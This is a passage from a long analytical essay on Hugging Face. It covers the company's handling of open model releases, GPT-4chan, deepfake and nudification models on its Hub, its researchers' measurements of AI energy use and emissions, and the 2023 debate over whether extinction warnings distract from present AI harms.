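When a release is more open, outsiders can audit the model more thoroughly and power is less concentrated in a few companies, but developers have less control over misuse. Hugging Face funded the paper and earns its money from shared models, yet Solaiman doesn't conclude that more openness is always better. She warns that an open process without ethical consideration can cause harm, and recommends combining documentation, filters, platform rules and licences because none is enough alone. She also concedes that licences are hard to enforce once people can download a model.

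ChatGPT is still a hosted service, although OpenAI also sells API access to the models behind it. Alibaba's open Qwen models count as downloadable because the company publishes their weights but not their training data. BLOOM counts as fully open only on a generous reading, because BigScience withheld more than half of its datasets. Solaiman asks only for a basic level of access and documentation for each component.

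The gradient measures access to a model but not what its licence permits. According to McDuff and colleagues, Qwen's licence has no list of forbidden uses, so a Qwen user is allowed to do more with the model than a BLOOM user but can find out less about how it was made. The gradient's even steps can also mislead, because a company that hosts a model can cut off an abusive user at any time but cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version.

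### GPT-4chan

BigScience could set terms for its own model, but most models on the Hub belong to other people. On 3 June 2022, a few weeks before BLOOM's release, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan, according to The Gradient (2022). He made it by training GPT-J, an open model, on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, a board known for racist abuse on the forum 4chan. Nine copies of his bot then posted about 15,000 messages there in a day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic (Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022)). Kilcher also put the model on the Hub for anyone to download.

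In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on GPT-4chan's model page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bot loose on the public. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment and that access to the model should require an application, as it does for some medical data. Kilcher challenged her to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-J did not. This was an early appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Another user answered that GPT-4chan was exceptionally prone to producing abuse, which people could now automate on a large scale.

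Delangue joined the discussion and called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that after much internal debate the company had kept the model up, because its model card and the video carried warnings about its faults and the company had disabled the tool for running it in a browser. He thought researchers could learn from the model, since it had scored higher than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Other users replied that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for restricting access, and Delangue told Vice that the company had since blocked all downloads. By then a user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

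The model card described GPT-4chan's risks as intended but protected nobody, because the people most likely to misuse the model wanted exactly what the card described. The open discussion worked better. Delangue gave his reasons in public, critics answered them, and the company changed its decision without a proven case of harm from the downloads. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that waiting for one would be absurd when the harm was so foreseeable. People worried about extinction reason the same way, so critics who ask them for evidence that harm has already happened apply a stricter standard than Hugging Face did here.

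### Models of real people

The second case involved much clearer victims. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of image generators, counted more than 34,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority on a rival site, Civitai. Most of these models are small files that adapt an existing generator to draw one person. In May 2025 Civitai banned them, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Its users began copying the files elsewhere.

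That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to the Hub. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model" and ran a separate website where people could look up which celebrity each one depicted. A few had other possible uses, such as satire in the case of two Vladimir Putin models, but the vast majority depicted famous women. Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made without explicit consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions.

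Hugging Face did respond to a follow-up article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said that staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report violations. After Transformer sent links, the company removed some of the files and left others. The disguised names are only a partial excuse, because many of the files Transformer found had explicit names. University researchers had also already compiled a list of the deleted Civitai models with their digital fingerprints, and Hugging Face could in principle have checked its uploads against those fingerprints.

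The company had also been stricter before. While Joe Biden was US president, a co-founder removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, partly on the grounds that impersonation without consent broke the site's terms. But 404 Media found similar models of Biden still online.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the Hub still held tools for making fake nude images of politicians and entertainers, and that most of the uploaders it had identified in 2025 still had accounts. The report cites the same consent rule as the year before, so Hugging Face had apparently not added a specific ban on such models.

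In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the European watchdog AI Forensics then examined Spaces, the Hub's web pages for running a model without installing anything. They had a language model read the code of popular Spaces and found that 3% checked their output for explicit content and none checked what users asked for. Seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed an AI-generated person on request. The researchers also set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and in a week logged 1,081 different requests, 73% of which they classed as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

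The percentages are less certain than they look because the team recorded nothing about who sent each request. One person who got the error message and tried ten new wordings could be counted ten times. But even a much lower share would be alarming, and the finding about missing safeguards does not depend on the percentages. Two days after the report came out, a letter to the company on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the test of the nine models. A European ban on tools for making such images was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

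Spaces are the most damaging part of Hugging Face's record because the company could require a filter on a Space or shut it down, whereas nobody can recall open weights once they are released. A Space is hosted access in Solaiman's terms, and AI Forensics describes the tools it found as running on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

Hugging Face's leaders already considered the harm serious. In 2024 senior staff had written in *Teen Vogue* that deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice". There is also no sign that worry about extinction distracted them. Weak incentives are a better explanation, since Civitai acted when payment processors threatened its income and Hugging Face acted, in part, when journalists sent it links. This is evidence against the argument that companies neglect present harms because existential risk distracts them, although it supports one of that argument's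 premises, that public attention gets results.

The failure shows that a company can employ prominent advocates of putting present harms first and still leave a well-documented present harm largely for outsiders to find. It does not show that Mitchell or Luccioni was wrong about that priority, and the reporting does not establish how much say the ethics researchers had over enforcement. Waiting for outsiders' reports would also be a poor way to handle a more dangerous model, such as one that helped people make biological weapons.

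## 2019 to 2026: measuring the energy and carbon cost of AI

Hugging Face's researchers did much of the work of measuring AI's energy use and carbon emissions. Luccioni, who led that work, began it before she joined the company. In 2019 the computer scientist Emma Strubell and two colleagues published the first estimate of the emissions from training an AI model. The same year, Luccioni and three co-authors released a calculator that other researchers could use to estimate the emissions from training their own models. She later helped develop CodeCarbon, a free program that tracks the electricity a model uses while it runs.

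### From electricity to emissions

The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Developers train and run most large models on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour. The overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, since cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gas that power stations release for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, uses this method. Researchers give the result in CO2-equivalent, which converts every greenhouse gas into the mass of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, so a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

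The power term is the hardest to estimate. A GPU draws less power when it is waiting for work, so the best method is to read the chip's sensor during the run, as CodeCarbon does. Researchers without readings use the manufacturer's rated maximum, which gives an upper limit. The simple formula also leaves out most of the electricity that idle servers use and all the emissions from making the hardware.

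### The footprint of BLOOM

In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) tried to include these missing parts for the model BigScience had trained in France.

| Source of emissions | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs | 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh, at 57 g per kWh | 24.7 |
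| Idle power | About 91 kW for 118 days = 256,646 kWh, at 57 g per kWh | 14.6 |
| Making the hardware | BLOOM's share of the lifetime of the servers and GPUs | 11.2 |
| Total | | 50.5 |

For the second row, they compared the power that part of the Jean Zay supercomputer drew in different states. It drew 27 kilowatts (kW) with the servers off and only the network, storage and cooling running. Idle servers added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW. For the third row, they assumed that making a server released 2,500 kg of CO2 equivalent and making a GPU at least 150 kg, and spread those amounts over six years of use. The GPU figure was an outside estimate because Nvidia did not disclose its own.

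The first two rows probably overlap. Luccioni and colleagues could not track the GPUs' power throughout training, so they assumed every chip ran at its rated 400 watts. That maximum already includes what a GPU draws when idle, and the second row counts it again. The whole system drew about 200 kW during training. Over 118 days, this comes to roughly 568,000 kWh, or 32 tonnes, compared with 39 in the table.

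The third row is probably too low, because it leaves out cooling equipment and network switches. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) has more complete data for a smaller French model, trained on newer chips at Jean Zay, and puts its footprint at 21.1 tonnes. Manufacturing, along with small refrigerant leaks and some diesel, made up 46% of emissions from the part of the machine with those chips. The computing nodes accounted for only about two-fifths of that 46%, and the rest came mostly from storage, cooling and power equipment. The 46% share would have been higher if the study had spread the computing hardware's manufacturing emissions over six years, as the BLOOM study did, instead of ten.

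Cleaner electricity also increases manufacturing's share of total emissions. The French grid's carbon intensity had fallen to 21.7 g per kWh by the time of the Lucie study. *Green500* (2026), a study of the Kuma computing cluster, puts manufacturing emissions at 23 g per GPU-hour, compared with 40 g to 500 g for electricity, depending on the grid.

The choice of grid matters far more than any of these corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about three times as much energy to train as BLOOM but caused 20 times the emissions. Meta's OPT took a quarter less energy than BLOOM but caused nearly three times the emissions. At the American average of 385 g per kWh that *LLaMA* uses, the electricity in the first row of the table would have produced 167 tonnes. Outsiders who don't know where a developer trained a model can therefore badly misjudge its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model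 Training Keep Rising* (2025) applied a general method to many models and got 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80. It attributes the difference to its assumptions about the location and the electricity supply.

BLOOM's final training run caused 37% of the project's 66 tonnes of emissions from GPU electricity. The rest came from experiments, smaller models and tests, so a developer who reports only the final run can leave out more than half of the total.

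Even so, BLOOM is tiny by present standards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At full power, it could use as much energy as BLOOM's training (433,196 kWh) in about 27 minutes. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts emissions from training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 15,000 tonnes, about 300 times BLOOM's total.

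### What it costs to answer a query

A developer trains a model once, but users may run it billions of times. The BLOOM study included an early attempt to measure the energy used in running a model, which is called inference. Luccioni and her co-authors ran BLOOM on 16 GPUs in Google's cloud for about 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. About three-quarters of that energy kept the model in memory, ready to answer, so the energy per request would have been much lower with more traffic.

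Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, then compared 88 models on ten tasks. For each task, they ran popular models from the Hub on 1,000 queries from each of three datasets and repeated every run ten times. They used one type of GPU in one Oregon data centre and measured the electricity with CodeCarbon. On average, classifying 1,000 texts took 0.002 kWh, generating 1,000 short texts 0.047 kWh and generating 1,000 images 2.9 kWh. The least efficient image generator used about half a smartphone charge per image.

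Luccioni and colleagues considered it more important that general-purpose models used much more energy than small specialised ones for the same simple job. One specialised model that rates sentiment emitted 0.32 g per 1,000 queries, while two general models emitted 2.66 g and 4.67 g on text classification. A specialised model only has to choose between a few categories, but a general one has to produce the word "positive" or "negative" from its whole vocabulary. The researchers saw no convincing case for using general models in well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation.

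That conclusion is less valid today than the measurements are. The general models in the study had at most 11 billion parameters, and people now use far more capable ones for work that no specialised model can do. Even in 2023, the general models were more accurate on average at classifying text. But a company that only wants to sort its customers' emails still has good reason to consider a small model.

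The absolute figures also come from a laboratory set-up. The researchers included the idle power of seven other GPUs in the same machine and sent queries one at a time, whereas large services process many together. The least efficient image generator they tested, Stable Diffusion XL, used 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images. When Luccioni's next project tested the same model in February 2025, on newer chips and counting only GPU energy, the figure was 1.64 kWh.

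*Power Hungry Processing* also estimated how many queries a model must answer before answering them has used as much energy as training did. For a version of BLOOM with seven billion parameters, the estimate was about 590 million queries. Ten million people sending one query a day would reach that number in about two months.

### The AI Energy Score

In February 2025, Luccioni and partners at Salesforce and the Canadian AI company Cohere turned this method into a public rating and presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) compares the rating to the labels on household appliances. The first edition covered 166 models.

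AI Energy Score closely follows the test set-up of the 2023 study. It uses ten tasks, each with 1,000 examples from three datasets, and records energy use with CodeCarbon. All official tests run on Nvidia H100 GPUs. It rates text generators in three separate classes, according to whether they need a consumer GPU, one data-centre GPU or several. Models get one to five stars, with five for the most efficient. The organisers planned to recalculate the stars about every six months as new models came out.

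The stars are much less informative than the measurements behind them. The scheme divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use for a task into five equal bands, so one very inefficient model can stretch the range until nearly every other model gets five stars. In the question-answering task in December 2025, the least efficient model used 178 Wh per 1,000 queries. Models that used 34 Wh and 0.06 Wh therefore both got five stars, though the first used more than 500 times as much energy. The watt-hours are more useful to a buyer, along with a separate test of quality, because the rating does not measure how good the answers are.

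The December 2025 edition added reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Fortune (2025) reported that they used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) put the figure at 100 times. Neither average describes a typical model well. Among the five small models with results in both modes on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the increase ranges from 46-fold for one of Alibaba's to almost 700-fold for Hugging Face's own SmolLM3, which needed 18 Wh for 1,000 queries without reasoning and 12,791 Wh with it.

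Independent measurements show that energy use depends heavily on the choice of model. A University of Michigan team found that the energy needs of open-weight models vary by up to a factor of 300 on some tasks (Michigan Engineering, 2026). Efficient models can also perform well. Hugging Face tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, and called them both efficient and high-performing.

This testing depends on openness, since the project can measure an open model without the developer's help. The December 2025 leaderboard includes open models from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and Alibaba, which the companies did not have to submit. For a closed model, the developer must run the test itself, upload the logs and attest that they are accurate. Hugging Face said at the launch that it especially wanted to test the proprietary models with millions of daily users, but there is little sign that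 their developers have taken part.

### What the companies publish instead

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 g of CO2-equivalent. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes the company's claim that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year and emissions 44-fold.

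Others have reached similar numbers. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study on Microsoft's website, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient, large-scale use. It argues that prominent public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions unlike those of a real service. BLOOM's 4 Wh is about 13 times the Microsoft figure. Microsoft has an interest in low estimates, but the explanation is sound, and Luccioni's finding about idle memory supports it.

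The BLOOM study had already recommended that developers report energy, carbon intensity and data-centre overhead separately, and include the emissions from research and testing. Google's figures fall short of this standard. They give only a median, which does not show how much energy the most energy-intensive prompts use, and the Microsoft study estimates that long reasoning and tasks for AI agents take over ten times as much energy. They also exclude training, images and video. Above all, Google did not say how many prompts it handles, so outsiders cannot calculate its total.

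Google's carbon figure of 0.03 g for 0.24 Wh works out to about 125 g per kWh, a third of the American average, because Google counts clean electricity that it has contracted to buy. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, are wary of such market-based accounting. They accept that companies will need purchase agreements and offsets for now, but say it is hard to prove that an offset paid for a reduction that would not have happened anyway. Offsets also rarely help the people who live near a data centre.

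Luccioni has not always used the newest figures herself. At her talk in Hawaii in August 2026, she said that every 20 to 50 questions to a chatbot such as ChatGPT take half a litre of water, according to Maui News. This appears to be a 2023 estimate for GPT-3. That is 10 to 25 millilitres per question, at least 38 times what Google reported. Google left out the water that power stations use, which explains part of the gap, but Luccioni should have told her audience that the estimate was for a much older model. She was more careful about AI's total effect on the world, saying "We just don't know."

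### Rebound effects

Efficiency gains may not reduce AI's total energy use, even if energy per prompt really fell 33-fold in a year. Google researchers led by David Patterson predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* responds with an argument from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power made it worthwhile to use engines in more places.

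Economists call this a rebound effect. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires better efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose the energy and price per query both fall by a factor of *k*. If a 1% fall in price raises use by *e*%, the number of queries grows by a factor of *k*^*e*, and total energy changes by a factor of *k*^(*e*−1). With a 33-fold gain in efficiency, total energy would fall to about a sixth if *e* were 0.5, stay the same if *e* were 1, and double if *e* were 1.2.

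The argument therefore depends on the size of *e*, and researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms by which AI harms the environment. But *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, describes research on AI's systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual. The review's description fits AI better, because rebound is familiar from coal and other goods but hardly anyone has measured it for AI.

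Google reported in 2024 that its emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, mainly because of its data centres, and Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020. These increases are weaker evidence for rebound than they seem, because people would have used AI more as it improved even if its efficiency had stayed the same. Most chatbot users also don't pay per query, so lower costs affect them only through what companies choose to offer. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) describes how companies build AI into search engines, office software and phones once it is cheap to serve, and can defend each addition as small. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that efficiency gains now go into greater capabilities instead of lower consumption.

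Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge the best counter-example, the dot-com boom, when forecasters predicted a huge rise in computers' electricity use that never came, partly because data centres became much more efficient. The three agree that poor data caused that mistake and may cause another, but don't accept that AI must follow the same path. The construction of sites the size of Colossus 2 suggests they are right to expect growth, whatever share of it comes from rebound.

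If efficiency alone can't be relied on, better information and rules matter more. An article at Tech Policy Press cites the rebound paper to argue that governments should compel companies to disclose their environmental impact. The weak response to the AI Energy Score from makers of closed models supports mandatory disclosure, much as empty model cards support compulsory documentation.

### The Sustainable AI Group

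Luccioni's new firm, the Sustainable AI Group, helps businesses measure and compare the environmental impact of the AI they use. She and her co-founder, Boris Gamazaychikov, had created the AI Energy Score while he was at Salesforce (Trellis, *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*). The firm has partnered with the AI institute Mila.

Her advice follows from her research. In Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, she recommends smaller models and running queries on local computers where possible. She also thinks corporate customers can get AI companies to disclose more, because those companies compete. This may work better than a public leaderboard, since a supplier that ignores a researcher's request may answer a large customer. The AI Energy Score's website already offers a sample contract clause under which failure to disclose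 could count as a breach. But suppliers need not publish what they tell a customer, so this approach could improve purchasing decisions without producing much open science.

The move also gives Luccioni a commercial interest in concern about AI's environmental impact, like the one Mitchell sees behind AI companies' talk of doom. But she published most of her data and code long before she had clients, so her claims are easier to check than most.

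### Energy as a rival priority

Measuring AI's energy use was a Hugging Face project, but the view that climate comes first is Luccioni's. AlgorithmWatch's *Community Building* (2023) reports that she considers the climate crisis the greatest global challenge today, and she gave a TED talk the same year arguing for attention to AI's current harms. Her view of the climate does not imply that AI's energy use matters more than the risk of extinction, because AI causes only a small part of climate change.

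A single text query uses very little electricity. At 0.31 Wh each, about 70 queries use as much as one smartphone charge, and a billion people each sending ten a day would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. AI Energy Score cites an estimate that AI as a whole used 100 TWh in 2025. Ordinary text queries can therefore explain only a small part of the total, and the rest presumably comes from training, images, video, long reasoning and the AI that companies build into other products. People have little reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but a company's figure for its median prompt doesn't answer questions about its total consumption.

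The total is still modest on a world scale. At the American average carbon intensity, 100 TWh would cause about 39 million tonnes of emissions, less than a thousandth of what humanity emits in a year. The worst forecast AI Energy Score cites is 1,370 TWh by 2035, which at the same intensity would cause roughly 530 million tonnes, or about 1% of current world emissions. That would be a serious addition when emissions need to fall quickly, and people near data centres bear more of the strain on power grids and water supplies. But it is hard to argue that a harm of this size outweighs even a modest chance that everyone dies.

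Researchers can measure AI's electricity use to several digits and can only guess at the probability of extinction, but the size of a harm doesn't depend on how precisely people can measure it. Luccioni's own paper *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* applies similar reasoning to the climate. It argues that a narrow focus on direct emissions misrepresents AI's effect, because the indirect effects may be larger and are much harder to count. One of its examples is a deal in which Microsoft supplied AI to help Exxon Mobil extract more oil. Microsoft employees estimated that the added emissions could come to more than six times the amount of carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year, yet Microsoft's accounts left them out. Someone who accepts this reasoning about emissions can't consistently set extinction aside on the grounds that nobody has measured it.

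The better argument for working on energy is that progress is possible and easy to check. A customer can switch to a smaller model and see the saving on the next test, and a government can require disclosure without taking a position on superintelligence. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether they are succeeding. Energy research also takes little away from alignment research, since it needs few people and doesn't compete for the same money or skills. This justifies much more energy measurement than there is now, alongside continued work on alignment.

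Concern about AI's emissions and concern about extinction support some of the same policies. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford want to challenge the commercial pressures behind uncontrolled AI growth, and building data centres more slowly would both reduce emissions and give alignment researchers more time. The two concerns conflict over efficiency. A more efficient way to train models helps the climate if total computing stays the same, but to someone worried about extinction, it also means that more organisations can afford to build dangerous systems. If the rebound argument is right, greater efficiency could also harm the climate by increasing total computing.

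A person can still consider AI's energy use a more important concern than extinction if they think the chance of extinction from AI is close to zero. But that ranking would depend on doubts about what AI can do, which measurements of electricity use can't support.

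## 2023 to 2025: the replies to extinction warnings and the distraction argument

Luccioni and Mitchell publicly expressed their doubts about the risk of extinction from AI in the spring of 2023, when two appeals by AI researchers and executives brought the subject into the news. Reporters quoted both women under their Hugging Face job titles, but they were giving their own views, not company policy.

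### The pause letter

The first appeal came in late March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Its open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, according to Goudarzi (2023). They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

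The letter's first citation was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Mitchell and Gebru had written with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including one their paper had also made, to mark synthetic media to distinguish it from real media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

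They also objected to how the letter described the danger. According to the summary that DAIR, Gebru's research institute, published with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A regulator can identify who is responsible for a company's decision to sell a product, but nobody in particular has to answer for a danger that comes from a "digital mind". The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

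Mitchell added in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This was a fair complaint, since the proposal depended on that phrase. She also said that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of" the institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

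Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection" in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She wanted laws about where and when people may use language models, and a duty to disclose the models' training data and capabilities. She also wrote *The Call to Halt ‘Dangerous’ AI Research Ignores a Simple Truth* for Wired.

The two sides shared more concerns than the exchange suggests. Bender told her followers that the harms had always been about the "concentration of power in the hands of people", and about damage to information and nature. At a press conference for the letter, Bengio also warned of concentrated power and of tools that could destabilise democracy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the current risk was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". The two sides disagreed about whether the systems themselves might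 one day become uncontrollable.

### The extinction statement

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Mitchell was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade there, especially after Google forced Gebru out, according to Fortune (2023). Her complaint is about Hinton's conduct, not his arguments, but it helps explain her impatience. Gebru had lost her job over warnings about existing language models, and the press now treated Hinton, who had kept quiet, as the one warning people about AI.

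The second appeal came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* says that experts can find it hard to voice their most severe concerns, and that a short statement would help. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had worried in private, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

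Luccioni repeated her charge in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, and this time named companies like OpenAI as the beneficiaries. She thought they wanted to "control the narrative" and draw public attention away from consent for training data, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. She called the statement a misdirection towards what "suits their narrative and business model". Bender called it a media stunt. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, asked why something had to be an existential risk "in order to matter".

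Hendrycks had anticipated part of this in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society was already grappling with, and said that governments and the industry "need to also" confront the threat to human existence. The signed statement does not address how to divide effort between these immediate risks and extinction.

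Mitchell's best-known contribution is the claim that doom talk helps the companies that spread it, but that wording comes from TIME's 2023 profile, and her own quoted remarks are narrower. She had criticized the pause letter as serving its backers, and when TIME asked what kept her up at night, she said it was less the technology than "the culture that is creating it".

### Luccioni's TED talk

Luccioni took the argument to a wider audience at the TEDWomen conference in a ten-minute talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, which TED lists under October 2023. She begins with an email from a stranger saying that her work was going to end humanity. She replies that she doesn't know what will happen in 10 or 20 years, "and nobody really does", but that some "pretty nasty things" are going on already.

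Luccioni's examples come mostly from research she had done or tools she had used. She describes BLOOM's carbon footprint and a finding that a larger language model can emit 14 times as much carbon as a smaller one for the same task. She then turns to consent, describing how she looked herself up in a search tool that a group founded by artists had built for LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and text used in AI training. Two of the first pictures showed her at events where she had spoken. The rest were of other women, probably also called Sasha, who had posted photographs of themselves online.

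The published description of Luccioni's talk opens with the claim that "AI won't kill us all". This is much stronger than her opening remarks, in which she leaves the question open and asks for work on things people can measure now. The title also claims too much. It implies that extinction is the wrong reason to worry, but nobody can know that if nobody can see 20 years ahead.

### The argument in five premises

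Put together, the critics' remarks amount to an argument with five premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention and political effort to spend.
2. Warnings about extinction take some of it away from present harms.
3. The warnings rest on powers that AI systems do not have.
4. The warnings serve AI companies, because they make the products seem mighty and steer regulation away from what the companies are doing now.
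5. Remedies for present harms are known, and would also reduce later dangers.

The conclusion is that public debate and policy should concentrate on present harms and give little attention to extinction. No critic set out the argument in quite this form. Luccioni gave the second, third and fourth premises in her statements to Vice and hinted at the fifth.

The first two premises alone don't support the conclusion. They show only that extinction warnings draw attention away from other problems, as every warning does. A doctor who finds a tumour draws the patient's attention away from a sprained ankle, but nobody calls that a distraction unless the tumour doesn't exist or treating the ankle would also cure it. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 5, although people on both sides have argued far more about premise 2. Premise 4 is a proposed explanation of why the diversion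 happens.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently, as a claim about effects. The argument is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies frame the debate around the future and leads politicians to focus their legislation there too. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it draws attention from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though some distraction may occur. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

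### Limited attention

Nobody disputes premise 1. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, adds that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a profession or a parliament can end up focusing on the same thing. A few hundred famous signatories could therefore shift much more attention than their own.

The two kinds of AI risk don't necessarily compete mainly with each other. Someone who reads an article about extinction instead of the sports pages takes no attention away from the study of bias, and may read the next article about AI as well. The two do compete when an institution has set aside a fixed amount for AI as a whole, such as a summit's sessions, a regulator's specialists or the money in a foundation's AI programme. When Mitchell spoke to House Democrats in July 2023, she treated the division of attention among harms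 as something for them to work out, and said it should be "well-informed, nuanced, and coherent".

### Evidence on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested premise 2 directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

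They divided the participants into four groups. The first read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, the second read five about its immediate dangers, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened.

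The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look convincing by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
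|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
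| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

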